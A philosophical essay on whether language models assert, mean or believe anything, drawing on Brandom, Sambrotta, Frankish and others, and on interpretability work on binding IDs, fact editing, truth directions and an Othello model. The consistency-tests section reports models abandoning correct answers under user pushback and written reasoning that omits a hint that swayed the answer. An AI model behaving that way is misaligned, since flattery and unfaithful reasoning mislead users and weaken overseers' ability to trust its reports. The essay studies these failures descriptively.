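Brandom imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever someone points it at something "grivey". We could point it at things around the house and discover that cats and doorknobs are grivey and that dogs and microphones are not. We might never misapply the word, but we would not know what we had found out about cats, because nothing would follow from a cat's being grivey.

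Similarly, someone clearing an attic who sees red stickers on some boxes and green ones on others can infer only that the boxes in each group have something in common. Once the owner explains that red means "throw away" and green means "keep", she can treat the stickers as descriptions. As Sellars put it, the expressions we use to describe objects "locate these objects in a space of implications".

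Brandom also draws on the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued that a word's meaning includes both the circumstances in which people may apply it and the consequences of applying it. Two sentences can share the same circumstances but have different consequences. Brandom may say "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning will not strike him dead in the next minute.

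Brandom accepts that we can draw conclusions from the parrot's squawk too, since it is good evidence that something red is nearby, but he says the same is true of a photocell that responds to red light. When John says that the traffic light is red, a hearer can also use *what he said* as a premise and conclude that the traffic ought to stop. If the hearer instead concludes that John can see the light, that follows from John's saying it, not from the light's being red.

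### Statements as commitments

On this view, a proposition is whatever can serve as both a premise and a conclusion in reasoning. Someone who asserts a proposition lets others use it as a premise, and they can ask what entitles her to it. She is also committed to its consequences. If Ann says that the postbox is red all over, she cannot add that it is green without taking back her first claim.

These commitments differ from habits of thought. Ann is committed to the postbox's being coloured even if she never thinks of it, just as a tenant is committed to the clauses of a lease she didn't read. This distinction helps Brandom answer an objection. If the meaning of "red" depended on the inferences each speaker is inclined to make, a physicist and a five-year-old would hardly ever mean the same thing by it. Brandom can reply that the same standards apply to both, although the child has mastered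 fewer of them. The reply is only partly satisfying, because communities also disagree about which inferences are good.

Brandom explains names in the same terms. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he starts with statements and asks how replacing one expression with another affects what follows from them, rather than building statements up from words that stand for things. If Paris is the French capital, then "The French capital is large" follows from "Paris is large", and vice versa. Replacing a verb often gives an inference that works only one way. For example, "Ann moved" follows from "Ann ran", but not the other way round. For Brandom, the two-way pattern is characteristic of expressions that stand for objects.

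He similarly explains what we do when we say what a statement is about. Suppose Ben says that the man by the door is a thief, and Ann knows that this man is her brother. She can report that Ben said *of her brother* that he is a thief. Describing the man in her own terms lets her use Ben's claim in her own reasoning. If Ben is right, her brother is a thief, and she may have reason to hide her purse.

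So for Brandom, being about a thing depends on saying that something is so. "Ahmed" can name a boy when a teacher calls the register only because people also use it in sentences such as "Ahmed is absent". On this view, a vervet's chirp at a leopard is at most a label. Brandom's claim is much stronger than Plato's, which was only that a list of names states nothing.

Inferences may not be enough to connect a name with one particular object. If there were an exact duplicate of Paris on a distant planet, the inferences we make about Paris would fit the duplicate equally well, but our word would still refer to the city in France. Kripke would explain this by the history of the name. Brandom can include that history, because he thinks that a later use of a name depends on earlier ones, much as "she" depends on a name used earlier in a conversation. He can also include what people say when they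 are in Paris. But then the connections with the city are what distinguish Paris from its duplicate, and a critic will say that reference consists in those connections.

### What a model trained on text has

Language models learn many connections between words, and some researchers think this gives the models' words meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version of this view in which a concept's meaning depends mainly on its role among other concepts.

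Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, or ants could use a chemical signal as a stamp. We would recognise these as stamps if someone paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept of a stamp depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. They compare this with the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them on its own. People can reason with the equation while knowing very little about what mass ultimately is.

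Piantadosi and Hill can use this to answer Bender and Koller's octopus example. They accept that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like. But the word "water" had meaning even when people didn't know that water is H₂O and couldn't identify it by its chemical composition. Learning the composition enriched a concept they already had. Piantadosi and Hill think giving a model pictures would similarly enrich its concepts rather than create them.

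They also explain how a model could learn such roles by predicting text. People's concepts affect what they write, so text contains evidence of how those concepts are related. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's position, because gravity produced the motion they measured. According to Piantadosi and Hill, whether a particular model has learned these roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and the fact that developers trained it to predict words doesn't settle the question.

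Piantadosi and Hill's postage stamp example proves less than they suggest. It shows that nobody learns the word from a complete list of stamps, and few people who think words refer would disagree. Reference also seems more important for some words than for others. Piantadosi and Hill call it an optional aspect of a word's role, which is plausible for "justice" but not for "Paris".

A model trained only on text seems to have half of what Brandom requires for using the word "red". It produces the consequences of calling something red, which the parrot doesn't, but it cannot respond to red things as the parrot does. This would not matter for some words, such as "quark", which nobody applies just by looking and which Brandom counts as a purely theoretical concept, but people do apply "red" by looking. Chatbots that accept pictures can fill at least some of this gap.

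Fitting a pattern of inference may still not be enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an electronic AND gate fits the pattern for "and" without meaning anything by it. Piantadosi and Hill think that a symbol means "and" if it interacts with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. Brandom would agree that the interactions matter, but he thinks a speaker must also be subject to a standard that makes some inferences correct and others mistaken.

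### Following a rule and fitting one

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, uses this requirement to argue that current language models do not understand language. Computers can draw conclusions from premises, but Sambrotta thinks this shows only that they are disposed to make inferences, whereas meaning depends on the norms speakers bind themselves to.

The argument comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. Suppose the pupil adds two each time until he reaches 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. We say he has made a mistake. But everything he has written fits *some* rule, such as "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". If following a rule only meant behaving regularly, we could always choose a rule that fits what the pupil does, and he could never go wrong.

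It also does not help to suppose that he consults a statement of the rule in his head, because he would have to apply that statement correctly. If this required consulting a further rule, he would need another rule for applying that one. Sambrotta concludes that we cannot find out whether a computer follows rules by examining its internal states. This conclusion directly opposes Piantadosi and Hill, who want to look for meaning in the relations between a model's internal states. The title of Sambrotta's paper alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of.

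Language models illustrate the problem with regularities. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a 2% probability of coming after "The capital of France is", and the program happens to pick it. The output fits the model's statistics, since "Lyon" should appear about once in fifty attempts. To call it a mistake, we need another standard, such as the one English speakers hold each other to. Chatbot outputs in English are subject to that standard, but this does not show that the model follows it.

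Sambrotta holds that a language user must be answerable for what it produces. Others must be able to correct it, and it must be able to learn from praise and blame. Sambrotta doubts that we can hold current systems answerable, because they cannot suffer or enjoy anything and so cannot appreciate a punishment or reward. Some journals refuse to list ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility, but allow that it can make scientific contributions. If Sambrotta is right, this position is hard to defend, because something that cannot take responsibility does not use language.

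The appeal to suffering seems too strong. A company can make a false statement in its accounts, and a court can fine it, although the company feels nothing. Sambrotta could reply that companies act through people who do have feelings. But the company seems to be answerable because it has money, a legal identity and a record that others can inspect.

Training also resembles correction, since it adjusts a model in response to errors and people's ratings. "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that children receive a different kind of training, and Sambrotta (2026) agrees in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. An adult who corrects a child treats her as having committed herself to something and expects her to answer for it. On this view, training a model only brings its outputs closer to a statistical target, so the model acquires norms about which words go together,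 not about what follows from what.

This is hard to assess, because the contrast lies partly in how we describe the two kinds of training. People who rate a chatbot's answers often mark them down because they are false or because a conclusion does not follow, so the training target depends on judgements about inference. A better reason for the contrast is that the model has no standing among the people who correct it. They do not think it owes them a justification or an apology. But if standing depends on how members of a community treat one another, a chatbot could gain it because people came to treat it differently, without any change in the software. Sambrotta's earlier paper allows that future systems might have rights and responsibilities, but doesn't suggest that treating them as if they did would be enough.

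Krzanowski also thinks that language models lack commitment, and argues that consciousness would not provide it. Someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs she cannot read is conscious and copies them on purpose, but she means nothing by the signs, and they cannot express a belief of hers that might turn out to be false. A conscious language model could be in the same position.

The example supports this limited conclusion. But Krzanowski goes further and says that the copied signs get their meaning from an observer who interprets them. For many centuries nobody could read hieroglyphs, and it seems wrong to say that the inscriptions meant nothing until scholars deciphered them in the nineteenth century. The scholars discovered what the signs meant in Egyptian. The copyist also resembles the parrot more than she resembles a chatbot, because she could not answer if someone asked her in hieroglyphs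 whether the king in her inscription was dead.

Krzanowski adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, because nothing in the process distinguishes sense from nonsense. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view of inherited meaning, because an output may inherit meaning from the training text even if the system cannot detect whether that text has any.

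### Who answers for a chatbot's answer

If assertion requires commitment, who is committed when a chatbot outputs "Paris is the capital of France"? In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who interact with it must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model that has had only its first round of training fails the first condition, because its function is to continue text, whether or not the result is true. Further training for accuracy may give its outputs the function of describing, but they think such a model still fails the second condition. They also point out that a person can make an assertion through a chatbot, as a minister might through a press officer.

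Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that this last idea can cover most conversations with chatbots. An assistant might tell a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 p.m., when that is the showtime in Hong Kong. The user complains, and the assistant outputs an apology and a promise to be more careful. Löhr argues that we cannot make sense of this exchange without talking about commitments, which are owed to the particular user who relied on the answer. Yet the assistant seems unable to bear these commitments, and nobody else seems to have taken them on. We must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility, and Löhr prefers to broaden it.

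Sometimes a company is clearly responsible for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had used the chatbot to tell customers about its own fares, so it is reasonable to treat the answer as the airline's statement. It is much less plausible to treat a general-purpose chatbot's answer about the capital of France or the plot of a novel as a company's statement, since no company has adopted that particular answer as its own.

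Sambrotta's commentary rejects proxy assertion because ordinary conversations with chatbots have no identifiable person on whose behalf the system speaks. It also rejects the proposal that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like children who only partly grasp the norms of assertion, because Sambrotta thinks that models respond to norms of a different kind. The commentary instead calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts". They have the form of assertions, and users may treat them as assertions in a game of make-believe like the one Mallory describes, but no one takes on the usual commitments.

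This term names the problem but does little to solve it. If a user is right to rely on the answer, something must entitle her to. It could simply be evidence that the chatbot is reliable, but then she is treating its output as Brandom would treat the parrot's squawk. Besides concluding from the output that Paris is probably the capital, though, she can use the sentence itself as a premise, ask for reasons, and check it against another sentence, and she can't do most of this with the parrot.

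### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish reaches a similar conclusion about assertion, but he starts from a more permissive view of belief. He accepts Dennett's interpretationism, which attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. It output that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it output that he was not. It also output that a woman called Sally, who wanted to visit the town where Balzac was married, should go to Berdychiv.

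Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The answers are consequences of the sort that the parrot cannot draw. On another trial, though, ChatGPT output that the wedding was in Paris. Frankish recognises that models sometimes produce answers too incoherent to interpret in this way.

People assert things because they want to inform or persuade someone, or at least to keep a conversation going. Frankish sees no reason to attribute such desires to a chatbot, which has no needs that communication could meet. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, not that it enjoys winning. Similarly, he attributes to chatbots only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which means responding to text by the standards of cooperative human conversation. On his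 view, ChatGPT has many beliefs about Balzac, but when it answers a question it is only making a move in the chat game, not asserting, advising or warning.

This argument is less secure than it looks. A chess computer has no need to play chess either. If the way it plays justifies attributing to it a desire to play chess, then training a chatbot to give accurate answers might justify attributing to it a desire to inform people. Frankish can reply that we should attribute only the desires we need for prediction, and that the desire to play the chat game already predicts everything a chatbot outputs. But the rules of that game include being truthful and relevant, so wanting to play it well is quite close to wanting to inform the user.

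Frankish also describes a more demanding kind of belief, which is a policy of using a sentence as a premise. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will conclude that she should not eat the crackers, and will put them back. Frankish thinks that chatbots can imitate this reasoning but can use its conclusions only to produce more text. He was writing about systems that only converse, and his description is less accurate for a program that runs commands based on its output.

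### The case for full attribution

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT does make assertions and has a mind much like ours. They begin with what they regard as simple observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that the capital is Paris. They then claim that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. On their view, answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT, since it answers questions, has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

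Cappelen and Dever argue from the fact that we rely on these connections with people, without claiming that the connections hold by definition. For example, a teacher takes correct exam answers as evidence of knowledge. Suppose Adam agrees that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that he must give a reason for treating Claude differently from a student.

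The first step is the natural one to dispute. "It answered my question" can mean that the words on the screen were a correct answer, or that the system performed the act of answering. Everyone can observe the first, but Brandom and Sambrotta dispute the second, and our natural way of describing chatbots does not make it an observation. Someone hearing the parrot for the first time might also say that it had told her the postbox was red, but she would change her mind once she found that the parrot could not infer anything from its remark.

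Cappelen and Dever reply, with good reason, that further observation of ChatGPT tends to support the original description. If it outputs that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user objects that Gareth Evans did, it will acknowledge the mistake and correct its answer, which looks like withdrawing a commitment. But the correction usually changes only the text of that conversation, not the network's weights, so the same error may reappear in a new conversation. A person who behaved like this would seem not to have accepted the correction, or to have forgotten it.

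They also warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children often give irrelevant answers and adults hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. The warning is fair, but failures can still show how far a system uses its own outputs as premises.

### Tests of consistency

Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model could refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions. Early language models were unstable. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze asked several models to fill in missing words, and found that they barely distinguished "Birds can ..." from "Birds cannot ...". BERT, a model from Google, could complete both with "fly". In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether such models complete different wordings of the same fact the same way. They wrote 328 patterns for 38 relations, such as where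 a person was born, and the larger version of BERT gave matching answers for only about 61% of the pairs of wordings.

These models were much weaker than current chatbots, and nobody had trained them to answer questions. A later result is more surprising. In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. They reworded each fact many times. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. They then tested the model in both directions:

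| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The researchers found a similar gap in GPT-4's answers about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

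People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, and far more has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother. This may explain part of the result for celebrities, but it cannot explain the near-zero scores for invented facts. Anyone who had learned from thirty sentences that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* would have at least some idea who composed it.

Berglund and colleagues also noted that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied the difference between learning from training and from a prompt in "On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning" (2025), using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model did badly on reversals after further training on a set of facts, but very well when the same facts were in its prompt. Training worked better when the researchers had a model write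 out inferences from the facts and added these to the training text.

So a model may use a sentence as a premise when the sentence is in its input, yet fail to do so when it has only learned the sentence in training. A chatbot's earlier outputs stay in its input for the rest of the conversation. This resembles Brandom's picture of people keeping track of what each of them has committed to, except that the record is the conversation itself.

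Models do not always use that record well. In "LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do when given all the instructions at once, and revealed the instructions gradually over several turns instead. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. Models often guessed at a solution too early and kept relying on it even when later instructions did not fit.

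Language models can also give up a claim too easily. In "SycEval" (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. In about 15% of cases, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. People can be talked out of true beliefs too, but someone who understands a claim as a commitment should want a reason before withdrawing it.

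A model's written reasoning may also leave out something that affected its answer, even when the steps look like premises for it. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

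Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current chatbots fail. The tests do show that models differ from the parrot, since a system that can reverse a fact in its prompt draws at least some consequences. How much more they show depends on the theory of meaning. For Piantadosi and Hill, a model that cannot infer "B is A" from "A is B" is missing part of the role of "is", and one that improves on such tests acquires more of it. Sambrotta could accept a perfect score and still deny that the model had stated anything, because the score would show only a more reliable pattern.

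Brandom's distinction between commitments and habits makes it hard to take the failures as proof that models do not make statements. A man who says that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother commits himself to her having a son called Tom Cruise, and we hold him to that even if he is too confused to draw the conclusion. If a chatbot could make statements in the same sense, it would also be committed to consequences it failed to output. The tests measure only which consequences a model outputs, so they cannot establish whether it has any commitments.

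## Alice in Paris, Bob in Rome: whether models represent facts internally

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, and then asks where Bob lives. The answer "Rome" is correct, but outputs alone cannot show how the chatbot reached it. To investigate, researchers can record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

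If the answer depends on an internal state that represents Bob as living in Rome, then perhaps the answer is about Bob and Rome because of that state, and not only because it is in English. The state would have to differ from one that represents Alice as living in Rome and Bob in Paris, even though both situations involve the same people, cities and relation.

### The binding problem

We could represent each ingredient with a vector, which is a list of numbers:

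- Alice: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- Bob: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- Paris: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- Rome: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The sum of the four vectors is (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding each person to the right city first doesn't help. If Alice lives in Paris, the two pairs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). If she lives in Rome, they are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Either way, the pairs add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The two totals would match with other numbers too, because the order of addition doesn't affect the total. A fifth vector for living somewhere would change both totals equally.

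So the sum is like Plato's list of names. It determines who and what is involved, but not who lives where. To represent the fact, a system needs something that binds each person to a city. Psychologists and computer scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how brains or networks do this.

One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in 1990, is to multiply instead of adding, which gives a number for every possible pairing. In the order Alice–Paris, Alice–Rome, Bob–Paris, Bob–Rome, the original situation becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the reverse becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). This distinguishes the two situations, but with vectors like these a thousand people and a thousand cities would need a million numbers.

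A less demanding solution is to tag the vectors for the people and cities. Let *s* and *t* be two further vectors. If Alice lives in Paris, we add *s* to the vectors for Alice and Paris and *t* to those for Bob and Rome. A system can then find Bob's city by looking for the city with the same tag as Bob. This works only if the four tagged vectors stay separate, since adding them together would again give the same total in both situations. A language model can keep them separate because it computes a vector for each token.

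Tagging would also explain what philosophers call systematicity. Millière and Buckner's example is that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A system that can tag Alice and Paris as a pair can use the same ability to tag Alice and Rome.

### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use such tags, and called them binding IDs. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They drew the names and countries at random, so the model could not have learned the pairs in training.

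The researchers first replaced the activations for Alice's country with activations for a different country, copied from another prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and the same answer as before for Bob, so the information about each country was quite localized. Next, they altered the numbers that encode a token's position, so that the network processed Alice and Bob as if they had swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply matching each person with the nearest country.

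The most direct test was to swap the tags themselves. The researchers averaged the activations for the first person over 500 prompts with different names, did the same for the second person, and subtracted one average from the other. The names should cancel out and leave the difference between the two tags. They did the same for the countries. By adding this difference to one set of activations and subtracting it from the other, they could exchange the tags and leave the names and countries alone. These were the results, scored by what the prompt had originally stated:

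| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With one exchange, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. With both, it gave its original answers again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The exchanged tags also affected inferences. In a harder task for a larger model, the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, that the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model had to work out that Elizabeth, who lives in the capital of France, lives in Paris and so likes tan. It answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. Exchanging one set of tags cut this to about a quarter, and exchanging both restored it. So the pairing seems to act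 as a premise, whereas Brandom's parrot can't use "That's red" as one.

The experiments show that the models are sensitive to which person goes with which country, but not that a tag represents *living* in a country. When the researchers took tags from a task about which fruits people like and inserted them into the task about capitals, with three people instead of two, the model answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The same tag can link a person to a country or to a fruit, so something else must represent how they are linked. None of the tasks included two names that could exchange roles, as "Plato" and "Socrates" can in "Plato loves Socrates", where giving both names the same tag would not determine who loves whom.

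Feng and Steinhardt also found that, in a multiple-choice task, a model combined each letter directly with its option instead of using a separate tag.

### When binding fails

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart. For Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, the interesting cases were lists of up to 20. Earlier work had suggested that models find an answer by its place in the list, using something like the tag "second pair". The researchers tested this by copying the network's state just before its answer from one prompt to another. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The copied state comes from a prompt in which Ann is in second place and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. There are then three possible wrong answers, each with its own explanation:

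- "Jam" means the state indicated the second place in the list.
- "Ale" means it indicated Ann, who loves ale in the first prompt.
- "Pie" means it pointed directly to the word "pie".

The researchers found all three methods in each of the nine models they tested. Position largely determined the answer near the beginning or end of a long list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many other answers came from nearby positions, as if position indicated only roughly where the answer was. A formula combining all three methods predicted one model's probabilities with a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. So there may be no single state that is *the* representation of Ann's loving ale. Several cues usually agree, but they are less reliable in the middle of a long list.

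Mistakes of this kind matter more when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes used the right one on the wrong thing, such as by e-mailing the wrong Alex. Not all of these errors are failures to bind. If a user asks an agent to delete the old launch plan and there are several, the request doesn't specify which one, and the agent should ask.

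A wrong answer might mean that the model never bound the right pair, or that it did but failed to use the result. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities in 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight entities with eight tasks, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that predicts something from a model's activations, to predict the right task. When the models were wrong, the probe was still right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight tasks. When the researchers asked about another entity in the same list, the probe's prediction generally changed to match, so it was not just detecting which words were in the prompt.

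They then shifted the activations toward the probe's prediction, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, although the shift also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In these models, then, some errors occurred even though the activations contained the right pairing, but most errors were not of this kind. The task was also artificial.

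Models can also answer correctly without representing roles in a general way. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, such as "cup, pen, cup". If any token could be A or B in training, the networks learned to represent the two roles separately from the tokens, and replacing one role with the other inside the network reversed 98% of its answers. If each token was always A or always B in training, the networks answered similar examples almost perfectly, but this replacement almost never reversed an answer. When the vocabulary was small, these networks also failed when tokens appeared in new roles.

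Li and Webb found similar effects in a task about matching people with attributes, and in a simpler kind of network than those behind chatbots. They conclude that varied training data matters more than the design of the network. Training on text about many people in many cities favors learning a general method, because memorizing any particular pair helps little.

### Editing a stored fact

A chatbot can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without being told so in the prompt, because training has adjusted its weights. Experiments on such facts therefore have to cover the weights as well as the activations.

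In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model incomplete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", which made the correct answer, "Seattle", less probable. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had an especially large effect.

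The researchers then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model would give a false answer, such as completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". In tests on one model, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75% of cases, down from 78% before the edit. The edit therefore mostly changed what the model associated with one subject. This shows that the model is sensitive to an object and one of its properties, but it does not show sensitivity to truth, since the method installs a false answer as easily as a true one.

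Later work weakened the case that these edits change a model's beliefs. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, showed that the layers Meng's method identified were not reliably the best ones to edit. An edit's success in a certain layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there. "Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tested whether models also changed their answers about related facts. For example, a model edited to treat Jack as Johnny's son should also change its answers about Jack's siblings. The editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

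In "The Mirage of Model Editing" (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that earlier tests had also made editing look more successful than it was. Many supplied the correct beginning of an answer while the model produced the rest. When models answered ordinary questions without this help, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier studies. An edit may therefore change what a model outputs after certain words without changing anything we would call a representation of the fact.

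### Looking for truth

A name cannot be true or false, so an internal state that distinguished true statements from false ones would be good evidence that a model represents propositions. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, and reported average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needed no true-or-false labels. They looked for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation added up to one, as probabilities of truth should.

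Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised two objections in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023). When they trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on affirmative sentences and tested them on simple negations, the probes often did little better than guessing. A probe for truth should classify "Paris is not in France" as false even if its training data never included the word "not". Their second objection, to Burns's method, was that a statement and its negation cannot share certain other properties besides truth. If most people believe a statement, most people do not believe its negation, so the method could just as well find a direction for what most people believe.

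Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a stronger case in "The Geometry of Truth" (2023). They collected simple statements about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger and what Spanish words mean. For each set, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction often separated true from false statements in quite different sets, especially if they had computed it from statements together with their opposites. Some of the false statements were more probable as text than the true ones, so the direction did not just measure probability. When they added this direction to the activations for a false statement, the model became more likely to label the statement true.

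This intervention shows that the direction affects how a model classifies whole statements. The model is sensitive to something that usually goes with truth, but Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed. To distinguish truth from common belief, researchers would need statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and a model would need some way of learning that they are true.

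Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the failures with negation in "Truth is Universal" (2024). They found that models use two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two. Yuntai Bao and colleagues tested more models in "Probing the Geometry of Truth" (2025) and found that not all of them had a consistent truth direction, but more capable models tended to, particularly when the statements contained negations. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation thus seems to depend on the probe and the model, but their worry about properties that resemble truth is harder to answer.

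### A board that nobody described

The game of Othello avoids this difficulty because its rules determine what is on every square. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. It still learned to output legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on the activations of an untrained network.

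A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers have to manipulate a model's states to find out whether it uses them. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe would predict a piece of the other colour on a chosen square. The model's next moves then generally fitted the altered board. Even on boards that no legal game could produce, the model's predictions contained on average 0.06 errors after the change, compared with 2.59 without it.

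At first the probes had to be fairly complicated. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked if they classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The earlier probes had needed to be more complicated because the black-or-white description fitted the network less well.

If any of these experiments shows a model representing states of affairs, it is probably this one. The probes identify both a square and what is on it, and changing what the model represents as being on a given square affects its moves in the right way. The model's internal state also misrepresents the game when it corresponds to a black piece on a square that has a white one.

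The state may still represent less than the full board. In "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues took models trained on Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The models often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. A model that predicts moves needs to distinguish only positions that allow different moves, and those may be the only distinctions it represents.

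### Chalmers's thought log

Such studies mostly test one fact, or one sort of fact, at a time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more general aim of finding out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it has to each. The ideal would be a "thought log", a continuous record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then the judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of moving it there.

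Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", which is another case of the binding problem. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, since a system that believes that a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

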